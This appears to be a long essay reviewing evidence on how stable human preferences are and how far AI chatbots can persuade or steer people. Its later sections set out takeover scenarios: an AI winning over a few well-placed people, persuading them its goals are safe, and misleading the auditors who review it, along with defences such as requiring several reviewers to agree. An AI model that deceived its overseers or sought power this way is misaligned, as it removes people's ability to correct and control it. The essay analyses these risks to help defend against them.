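Here α is a constant. If dispositions are settled, φ is 0.5, and it rises towards 1 as more of the changes last. β measures how consistently people answer, and would be zero if they picked answers at random. The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Three groups of people took part between 2006 and 2014, and each person was interviewed three times over four years.

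Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour. For most, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 they found no evidence of lasting change. Many people gave different answers from one interview to the next, but they tended to go back to their earlier answers.

One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all the changes were slips or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129, would repeat their new answer at the third interview. 147 did, which is 18 more, and Kiley and Vaisey conclude that less than 1% of the sample changed their minds for good. The number who did is probably nearer 37, still only 1.6%, because the 129 already includes half of the people whose change lasted. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, no question had lasting changes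 in more than 5% of the sample.

The question with the highest φ was about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. φ was 0.95 in the group whose first interview came before Barack Obama's election and whose second came after it, and 0.57 in the group interviewed only while he was president. Someone could trust Obama more than George W. Bush without changing what she wants from a president.

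Changes also lasted longer when external circumstances reinforced them. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there, and people who switch parties may have to change their registration. Changes in party affiliation lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people said they were. An agent that gets someone to join a group may therefore have a more lasting effect than one that wins an argument with them.

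The test can miss steering that moves everyone by the same amount. If a broadcaster had made every American ten points more favorable to bus lanes between two interviews, the change would appear in α and leave φ unchanged. The test also can't distinguish misread questions from temporary changes of mind, so it may treat some real changes as errors. And the results describe people under the ordinary influences of those years, when nobody was trying hard to change their answers to most of these questions.

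### Waiting for the next generation

Public opinion can change a great deal even if individual adults hardly change their views. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few supported one that the General Social Survey dropped the question.

Public opinion can shift as older people die and younger people with other views take their place. Suppose 2% of adults are replaced each year, and 30% of those who die hold some view, compared with 80% of those who turn 18. Support will rise by one percentage point a year (0.02 × 50) without anyone changing their mind.

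Kiley and Vaisey found some support for the idea that people form their views while young and then keep them. The amount of lasting change differed by age on 22 questions, and on most of those, younger people changed more. They found no lasting change after age 30 in political ideology or in views on whether most people can be trusted. But older people changed more on eight of the 22, including one about whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to think about at 20. On most of the questions with some lasting change, age made no consistent difference.

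Many adults can also change their views at the same time. Support for both gay marriage and legal marijuana rose sharply in this period. Kiley and Vaisey found that many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage, while support for legal marijuana grew mainly because younger generations replaced older ones. They point out that gay marriage received enormous publicity and that leading politicians, including Obama, endorsed it.

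Other sociologists think this picture is too static. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, and that longer ones increasingly show attitudes and values changing after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Both sides could be right about their own data, since few people go through a transition such as having a first child or retiring within any given four years.

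### Prices from a Social Security number

If people make up their preferences when asked, irrelevant details of how they are asked should affect their answers. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in an experiment published in 2003. They showed 55 business students products such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their Social Security number into a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it.

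Students with high numbers offered much more. For the keyboard, the fifth with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated bottle of wine than for a lesser one. The students seemed to know which items they preferred, but not how much the items were worth to them in dollars.

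The size of the effect is doubtful. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012 and found that the number had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none for lottery tickets. What people will pay also depends partly on what they believe an item costs, and a student who has never bought a cordless keyboard may take any number in front of him as a hint about its price.

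### Defending an answer you didn't give

Experiments on "choice blindness" are harder to explain by missing information. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some rounds they used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained their "choice", sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

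People have little at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces. In a 2018 paper, Thomas Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues used political issues instead, and also measured what happened afterwards. In their first experiment, 140 people stated their opinions, and the researchers secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. The researchers asked some participants only to confirm the answers in front of them, and others to give their arguments as well.

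A week later, participants' attitudes were still closer to the false answers than they had been at the start. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the position, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 232 people. Users of the writing assistants also found themselves making a case that someone else had started. A chatbot that remembers its users could misreport what they once told it and ask them to explain, though these experiments didn't test that. They also didn't follow people beyond a week, so the changes may have faded later.

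### Practised and unpractised preferences

A person can have settled preferences about some things and make up her answers about others, or do some of each in a single answer. As a rough model, write

answer = w × S + (1 − w) × C

where S is her settled view, C is what the considerations now in her mind suggest, and w is how much the settled view counts. Suppose a message moves C by 30 points. If she has voted, argued and read about the subject for years and w is 0.9, her answer moves by 3 points. If she has barely thought about it and w is 0.3, it moves by 21. Once she forgets the message, C goes back and so does her answer, whichever kind of subject it is. A lasting change requires S to move, which arguing for the new view or living by it might achieve.

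This fits the finding that the chatbots swayed people more on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs than on the choice between Trump and Harris. It also fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that Americans answered questions about abortion much more consistently than questions about particular kinds of public spending.

Other results fit less well. Kiley and Vaisey also found consistent answers on some issues that got little publicity. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people with stronger analytical skills were better at catching the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics were not. If practising an opinion were enough to protect it, the politically involved should have done better.

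### Small changes in how options appear

If many choices depend on what comes to mind, someone who arranges the options might be able to steer people with little effort. Governments and companies have tried this with nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that leave every option available. For example, an employer might enrol new staff in a pension unless they opt out.

In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, with over two million participants, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the control group to above two thirds of it. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, and a small experiment only produces a clear result if it finds a large effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies with methods that estimate how many weak or null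 results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing results by obtaining data from all 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. These nudges raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

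Some nudges may still work even though the average effect is near zero. The studies varied a great deal, and after the correction, a real effect remained more plausible for changing defaults and the order of options than for giving people information or reminders. Still, the average suggests that arranging the options is an unreliable way to steer people. In Salvi and colleagues' study of book shoppers, putting sponsored books near the top of the search results barely changed what people chose. A pension default also works partly because people don't get round to changing it, so keeping the default is weak evidence of whether an employee wants a pension.

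### Warnings and training

Some people can resist influence because their preferences are settled. Others may need help, and the simplest way to help is to tell them what is influencing them.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. GPT-4.1 then argued about housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions in the second. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's position.

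The warning reduced attitude change by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. That figure averages percentage reductions across topics on which the chatbot's effects varied widely. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no warning moved by about 8 points, and the warning reduced that by about 2 points, which looks more like a quarter. The warning helped by either measure, but it may reduce attitude change by less than half in the conversations that move people most. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

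In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. People who know a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can probably tell which side it is on once it starts arguing. The warning also didn't measurably lower people's trust in AI generally, so they don't seem to have resisted persuasion by dismissing everything a chatbot might tell them.

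A longer lesson had a broadly similar effect. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had 274 Americans either watch a video on the history of AI or play a game in which they were a language model in training. The players predicted words, imitated example answers and picked replies people would rate highly. The game also showed them how a model can learn to flatter or manipulate. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money for no stated reason, or helped them book a hotel while marking some hotels as "Featured".

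The game lowered the odds of doing what the chatbot wanted by 42%. If half of the untrained people would have gone along with it, about 37% of the trained ones would. The true reduction in the odds could be anything from 4% to 65%. Fewer trained people gave to the charity, so the game may also lead people to refuse requests they would have been glad to grant. The trained people who did give money gave more to the charity than untrained people did, and less to the chatbot with no cause. This suggests they distinguished somewhat between the two requests, but these groups were small.

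### Labels

Many proposed laws, and the European Union's AI Act, would require companies to label AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the main evidence on whether labels reduce persuasion. In this experiment, 1,601 Americans were given the same GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and their views moved by nearly 10 points whatever the label said.

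People who were told that an expert AI model had written the message moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label, and about 1 point less than people who thought a human expert had written it. Both differences could be due to chance. The results are consistent with the AI label reducing the message's effect by up to 1.7 points compared with no label, which is less than a fifth of the total effect. But older participants reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to the human one.

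The researchers chose policies on which few people have firm views because they needed messages that would persuade people. So the 10 points are weak evidence of how far a message would shift someone's view on abortion. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured some readers.

In other studies, too, knowing about the AI wasn't enough to stop people from being persuaded. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), the voters in the experiments on three elections knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI and still changed their views. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognized that it was an AI.

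### Arguing back

Under some conditions, knowing that they are talking to an AI may even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. They believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued for the side they had rejected.

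In Tomaino's research, people who thought they were talking to an AI argued less. They used fewer words like "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and ended up more persuaded. When asked why, many said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change its mind. Arguing helps people resist persuasion because each rebuttal makes them think of another reason for what they already believed.

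The difference shrank when the researchers said the AI could be persuaded, or told participants to try to persuade it. It also shrank when participants read a message they couldn't answer, which probably explains why Gallegos and colleagues found no similar difference with written messages. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing about college fees was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. People may care enough about college fees and immigration to argue with anyone, while few care enough about when to go jogging to argue with an AI.

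Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 Americans chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response. If the AI agreed, they grew more confident in their choice. If it disagreed, their confidence didn't fall significantly, but they rated the AI as more machine-like and were less interested in asking it again. They read only one response and didn't converse with the AI, so the result doesn't contradict Tomaino's.

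Arguing back has limited value against a system that can keep producing arguments indefinitely. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendations, it often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers call "persuasion bombing". The consultants wanted help with the analysis and had no view of their own to defend, so their questions led the model to produce more arguments for its recommendations.

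### Two persuaders

Arguments from somebody else can help people resist persuasion. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tested this with beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who first read a weak attack on the belief and a reply to it resisted a later attack better than people who had read only arguments in its favour. McGuire compared this to vaccination.

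In experiments published in 2007 and 2010, Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that two opposing messages of about equal strength cancel out if people receive them together. They also found that a strong argument beats a weak one even if people hear the weak one more often. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

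Suppose two chatbots can each move someone by 10 points, in opposite directions. If she talks to both on the same day, she ends up where she began. If she talks to the second a month later, when 40% of the first effect remains, she ends up 6 points towards the second chatbot's side. Two equally persuasive sources therefore balance each other only if a voter hears both at about the same time. Otherwise, the one she hears last before an election has an advantage. However, Chong and Druckman found that people who thought carefully about the first message tended to stick with it.

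In American general elections, rival campaigns compete almost constantly to persuade voters. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign advertising and contact with voters, and their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in these elections was zero. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't choose by party. The lack of an average effect in general elections may be due to competition between campaigns, or to most voters having acted on their party loyalty for years. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

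Most of the AI persuaders in the experiments had no opponent. An opposing persuader would help most if it were about as capable and reached the same people.

### Influence that nobody notices

Warnings, training and arguing back all work by getting people to recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. Participants in the warning experiments could easily tell once the chatbot began to argue. Warnings failed with writing assistants, which made no argument that users could answer. Zakary Tormala, a researcher on a study described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, suggests that people are more open to opposing views from an AI because they think it isn't trying to persuade them.

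Of the situations these trained groups faced, the hotel booking in Fan and colleagues' experiment came closest to quiet influence. Trained participants chose the featured hotel less often than untrained participants and spent about a third longer on the task, but the statistical test covered all three situations together, so the hotel result alone is uncertain. Trained participants also rated the hotel assistant as more truthful, so if the lesson protected them, it doesn't seem to have done so by making them suspicious.

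Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A person can't inspect the reasons for a choice she believes she made alone. But a preference she has held and acted on for years will still resist influence whether or not she notices it, and an opposing message can reverse the effect even if she never realized that anyone had influenced her.

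Settled opinions and opposing arguments protect people least on subjects they have never thought about and that nobody else is arguing over, such as which kettle to buy or whether a new medical test is worth having. Opponents can't reply to a slant in an AI system's advice until someone notices it, so on these subjects an outside auditor would have to find it first.

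## What the evidence implies about far more capable AI

No experiment has tested a persuader far more capable than people in general, so every claim about one is an extrapolation. Kulveit's suggestion that such a system could easily change human preferences needs at least four premises:

1. A more capable system has more influence over people.
2. Its influence extends to what people value, not only to what they believe.
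3. The effects last, or add up when the system repeats them.
4. People can't avoid the influence, and nobody else offsets it.

Kulveit himself warns about arguments that depend on many assumptions. He imagines an economic analysis that takes ten important questions for granted, with a 60% chance of being right about each, and calculates that it would hold in only 0.6% of cases. By the same arithmetic, the claim about steering would have a 13% chance of being true if each of its four premises had a 60% chance. The premises aren't really independent, since one very capable system might make them all true, but capability alone isn't enough to establish the claim.

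### Whether ability brings influence

Anthropic's *Measuring model persuasiveness* compared three generations of its Claude models and found that people rated each more persuasive than the last. But *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a later experiment with 25,982 people, found that the leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, they could no longer detect any benefit from size. According to Bocconi University's *Persuasion scale why bigger AI doesn't mean better influence*, a model that can already write a solid 200-word argument gains little from being bigger.

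These findings are compatible, because the early models may still have been learning to stay on topic. But a 200-word message leaves little room for skill. In conversation, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and at that rate a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that later training and instructions affected a model's persuasiveness more than its size did. A system could therefore become much better at science or programming without becoming much more persuasive, unless its owner trained it to persuade or it had its own reasons to learn how.

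### Values, repetition and escape

There is less evidence that AI influences values. In most of the experiments, chatbots changed either a belief or a choice between things people already liked. The children in Bonn and Cologne who became more generous had months of contact with a mentor, and the mentors weren't trying to make them generous.

Values change enormously over centuries. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that many past cultures would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. This is good evidence that values can change, but weak evidence that anyone could have chosen how they changed.

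Researchers know even less about whether effects add up in someone who talks to a system every day. Suppose one conversation moves her by 13 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate and later conversations work as well as the first, monthly conversations would level off at about 22 points, measured just after each one. Daily conversations would level off at over 400 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100, so later conversations must do less than earlier ones. Nobody knows how much less, so daily use might move her by 15 points or by 80.

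So far, people have easily avoided persuasive chatbots, mostly by not answering them. That could change as people come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to become harder to refuse to use AI as more work and social life passes through AI systems, and compare this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

Competition between AI companies could offset some of their influence on users, but not on questions where the companies agree. Suppose two companies' assistants each move their users by 5 points, in opposite directions, and one company has 60% of the users. The average movement across all users is 1 point. But if both companies want the same thing, such as lighter regulation of AI, everyone moves 5 points in the same direction.

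### What extra capability could add

A more capable system might find better arguments, deliver more information per minute, understand the individual better, or control more of her surroundings.

Better arguments seem to add little in short exchanges. In the contest between human persuaders and AI, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that persuasiveness varied among humans in the same group by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so talent seems to have made little difference once people had similar preparation.

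A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about AI and political power, expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics long before it does at persuasion. The reader suspects that evolution shaped the human mind far more for persuasion than for mathematics. Feedback on persuasion is also slower, since software can check a proof at once but a change of mind may take months to confirm. AI has already overtaken expert humans at persuasion in text, which counts against this prediction. But it only tied with them when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so the reader may still be right about the quality of the arguments.

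The trend is clearer for the amount of information. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, though each extra claim seemed to add less than the one before.

Understanding the individual has added little to AI persuasion so far. Another reader of the essay suggests that an AI that could simulate someone accurately could test many arguments on the simulation, then use the best one on the real person. The chatbots that sent whichever reply had the highest predicted effect were a crude version of this, and the commercial models gained little from it. But the predictor knew very little about each listener, so the result may be weak evidence about what accurate simulations could do.

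There is no measured trend in AI's control over people's surroundings. Yet some of the largest and most lasting effects outside AI came from such control, including the language a child speaks and perhaps the size of Brazilian families. How much control an AI gets depends on what people hand over to it as well as on its ability.

### A limit set by the listener

More information helps persuade people only if they can take it in. In a typical 14-minute conversation, the AI persuaders wrote about 1,760 words. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so reading would take over half of the conversation, and the reader also has to type. The AI could write at most about twice as much before the reader ran out of time.

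The gain from adding more claims would probably be small. Persuasion rose by about 4 points as the number of claims rose from about 12 to 37. If it rises by a fixed amount each time the number of claims doubles, going from 37 to 74 would add roughly 2 to 3 points.

Prior commitments could set a second limit. In the earlier model of a survey answer, suppose a person's settled view, S, and the considerations on her mind are both at 20 out of 100, and S has a weight of 0.9. If an AI's argument raises the considerations to 100, her answer still rises only to 28. No argument could raise her answer further without changing S or its weight.

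Some data from Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge gives modest protection against AI persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a fair amount about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. They also note that limited attention and existing attitudes have historically kept opinions from changing much at scale, and that AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle.

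The reply is that the experiments have tested only a small part of what a capable system could do. The AI persuaders had a few minutes of text with a stranger, and ethics boards wouldn't have let them isolate people, threaten them or exploit a bereavement. Cult leaders do more than argue. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* mentions Charles Manson, who used drugs and power games on his followers. An AI that arranged someone's friendships and work could also change S itself over several years, because people often come to value the life they are living.

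The essay also discusses cases that people call "AI psychosis", in which users damage their lives under the influence of delusions that a chatbot encouraged. Its author accepts that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects more capable models to affect other people too. The cases show that averages can hide extreme effects, but not that a system could produce such an effect in a particular person it chose, or decide what that person would come to want.

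The reading limit therefore seems fairly firm for a short text conversation, but much less firm for a system that is present all day. Experiments with short conversations can neither rule out nor support the idea that such a system could strongly steer people.

### Spreading values without a takeover

An AI might have a large effect without completely controlling anyone's preferences. Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, has argued that a system with unusual values could promote them by ordinary cultural means. In her example, the AI's goal is to have red vertical stripes appear near the letter X. It could design a flag, invent an emoji or start using a slang word, and some people would adopt it.

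Grace thinks people often treat influence over the future as all or nothing, when 1% of the control might be worth about 1% of the future. If so, an AI too weak to take over the world could do better by openly promoting its values than by hiding them and waiting for a small chance of total power. Open promotion would also be easier for people to notice. Grace doesn't assume the result would be bad. For example, if an AI wants stripes and people like a striped flag, they lose nothing when the AI gets what it wants.

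People's preferences about stripes are easy to influence because almost nobody has a settled view about them. An AI that tried to get people to spend their savings on stripes would face preferences they have acted on for years. It would also compete with every other AI, company and movement seeking their attention, and its owner might retrain it after discovering what it was doing.

If people are hard to steer, though, Grace's argument implies that an AI unable to spread its values by persuasion has less reason to promote them openly and more reason to seek power in some other way.

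Kulveit's critic expected mass persuasion to come too late to matter for catastrophic risk. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* partly agrees, because its author expects a superintelligent system to have much faster routes to power, such as speeding up the development of self-replicating machines.

That reply works against a scenario in which AI must first change the values of whole populations, but less well against the essay's main scenario, in which an AI persuades only a few people in useful positions. The author argues that dictators with human abilities have taken over countries, so an AI could back several ambitious people and help whichever of them made progress.

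Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of winning over any one candidate. If it approaches 50 candidates and their responses are independent, it has a 92% chance of winning over at least one. But more than 40 people would have turned it down, and any of them could report it. The opponent in the debate behind the essay made a similar point, that societies, unlike software, notice strange events and push back.

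Even the winning candidate wouldn't help much if the AI still needed millions of people to run power stations and factories. When one reader of the essay asked what such an AI would do with its influence, another answered that it would convince people its goals were safe, get them to build robots that could do their jobs, and then take over. On this account, persuasion matters early, and it works by giving people a false belief about the AI, without necessarily changing their values.

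### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence without any AI plotting against them. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. Governments, for example, needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles.

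One account of culture compares it to evolution. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to carry them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, select and increasingly read most of what a culture produces, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community. People have slowly learned to recognise spam, but a harmful idea could spread faster than they learn to recognise the harm.

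One early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instruction could then make another company's model behave similarly. A pattern of machine behaviour had survived by spreading through human culture. Kulveit and colleagues say it did little harm, and nobody showed that it changed what its readers wanted.

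This kind of cultural change can happen without anyone steering it. People's preferences could drift a long way even if no AI system or owner could choose where they ended up, so evidence against precise steering is only partly reassuring.

Votes and consumer demand are supposed to correct institutions that stop serving people. If people are easy to steer, elections and markets may continue as before while the results mostly reflect the aims of whoever controls the persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which companies that profit from replacing workers use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which makes them even richer.

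If people are hard to steer, their votes and purchases still reflect what they want, but may have less influence. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If half of consumers boycotted everything nonessential, they would withdraw at most 35% of demand. If AI systems and their owners did most of the buying and consumer spending was only 20% of the economy, the same boycott would withdraw at most 10%. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies might likewise have less to fear from angry voters. The argument about institutions therefore doesn't depend on preferences being easy to change.

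Rival persuaders could help voters by exposing one another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion might let small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. It might instead put smaller groups at a greater disadvantage, because rich organisations could buy better systems and the companies that build the systems could decide which positions they will argue for. If companies did restrict positions in this way, equal access wouldn't make the contest fair. In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark (2026) asks whether society wants the market alone to allocate these capabilities, which he thinks would make advertising and marketing far more effective.

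### Economic models with fixed preferences

Economists often judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which makes sense only if the economy doesn't also produce those preferences. Suppose Marta would pay $30 for a kettle. Its maker can spend $8 on improving it, after which she would pay $40, or spend $1 on an AI assistant that persuades her to pay $40 for the old one. If she is easy to steer, the maker will choose the assistant. An economist who assumes her preferences are fixed would take the $40 as evidence of a better kettle and count the persuasion as a gain in her welfare.

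If Marta is hard to steer, the usual assumption causes little trouble, and the laws Kulveit suggests for protecting adult minds would restrict what people may hear for little benefit. Kulveit would still have other objections to economists' models. For example, models built around human consumption leave out an AI that owned property and spent money on its own goals, even though it would be a consumer.

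The experiment with book shoppers points to a case in between, in which a chatbot could redirect half of the people who would otherwise have bought something else, even though their tastes may not have changed. An economist could still model preferences as fixed, but could no longer assume that the best-selling product is the one people like best. Competition would help if shoppers could easily switch to an assistant that worked for them instead of the seller.

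Some economists do study how preferences form. Kulveit cites Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier's work on how parents and the surrounding culture pass preferences on. But an economist who commented on his essay said that journals make it very hard to question standard assumptions, because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risks. If so, the shortage of published models with changeable preferences partly reflects what journals accept, and is poor evidence that such models aren't needed.

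### Copying an AI's strategy

AI researchers often hope to build systems that help people get what they want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers whether people with such systems could compete successfully with AI systems that have other goals.

Suppose AI systems that don't share human goals control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If, for any strategy the AI systems could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an equivalent strategy, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, and people should keep 99% in total. Each group only needs to gain flexible influence, meaning influence it can decide how to use later.

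Christiano treats this as a useful default and lists eleven ways it could fail, three of which involve changes in values. The oldest is drift between generations. A 16th-century nobleman couldn't make his descendants share his views about the future, however much land he left them. Christiano worries less about this drift, partly because his own values came from many generations of it and he is inclined to extend the same trust to later generations. He worries more about changes unlike those of the past, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want.

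Another failure comes from defining an AI's goals by reference to a person. If an AI does whatever Paul wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by cutting off nearly all human contact, but few people would accept that.

The third failure arises when some values are easier to promote than others. Christiano imagines that it might be easier to convince people of a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than of something subtler. Suppose 1% of people hold the simple ideology, and each year it gains 1% of everyone else and loses nobody. After 50 years, 40% hold it. Nobody has taken property by force, and the other side couldn't copy the strategy because its values are harder to promote. If both sides were equally persuasive for their size, conversions would cancel out and the share would stay at 1%.

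Joe Carlsmith argues that even if researchers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people intend, good values might lose in the long run to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake. Easy persuasion would increase this risk if the values that spread best weren't the best values. If people are hard to steer, locust-like values would have to win by growing faster.

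How an AI should follow its user's wishes also depends on how stable those wishes are. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than a rival that pursues a goal without such mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI should go by the preferences its user would have on reflection. For example, a user may not be able to tell whether she is still in control, so the AI can't protect her control just by asking whether she feels in control.

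Another commenter replied that the purpose of reflection is to change some of our views, so an AI that served her reflective preferences would often displease her as she is now. If she is easy to steer, the problem gets worse, because the outcome of her reflection may depend on which arguments she hears and in what order. An AI could choose whichever outcome suited it and claim to be serving her. If she is hard to steer, her reflective preferences should usually be close to her present ones, at least if she has her facts right. Following her current wishes would then be safer, but she would keep any bad ones, and a well-meaning AI would have little chance of talking her out of them.

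### Human judgement as a check on AI

Companies that build AI rely on people to rate its answers, review its work and decide whether to release it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

An auditor who is easy to steer might come to care more about the AI's aims than about her instructions. Even if she keeps her own aims, a false belief can still lead her to a bad decision. The listeners who missed false claims in the contest between AI and humans were chatting for a survey fee, whereas an auditor has time, records and tools for checking. But she may be judging work she couldn't have done herself.

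Auditors can also be too stubborn. If an AI discovers a real danger in a plan that its overseers like, they need to be open enough to its arguments to change their minds.

Some protections don't depend on making people harder to persuade. For example, a company could limit how much and how fast an AI may write to an auditor, since similar limits removed AI's advantage over human experts. But the limited AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, and short messages could leave out details the auditor needs.

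A company could also require several people to agree. If an AI has a 5% chance of misleading any one reviewer, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, its chance of misleading at least three out of five is about 0.1%. Independence is difficult to achieve, because five reviewers who read the same polished report may all make the same mistake, and the chance could then be close to 5% again. Having each reviewer examine different evidence would help, as would giving some of them an AI from another company to look for faults in the report. The second AI helps only if it is capable enough to find the faults and its owner has nothing to gain from the same mistake.
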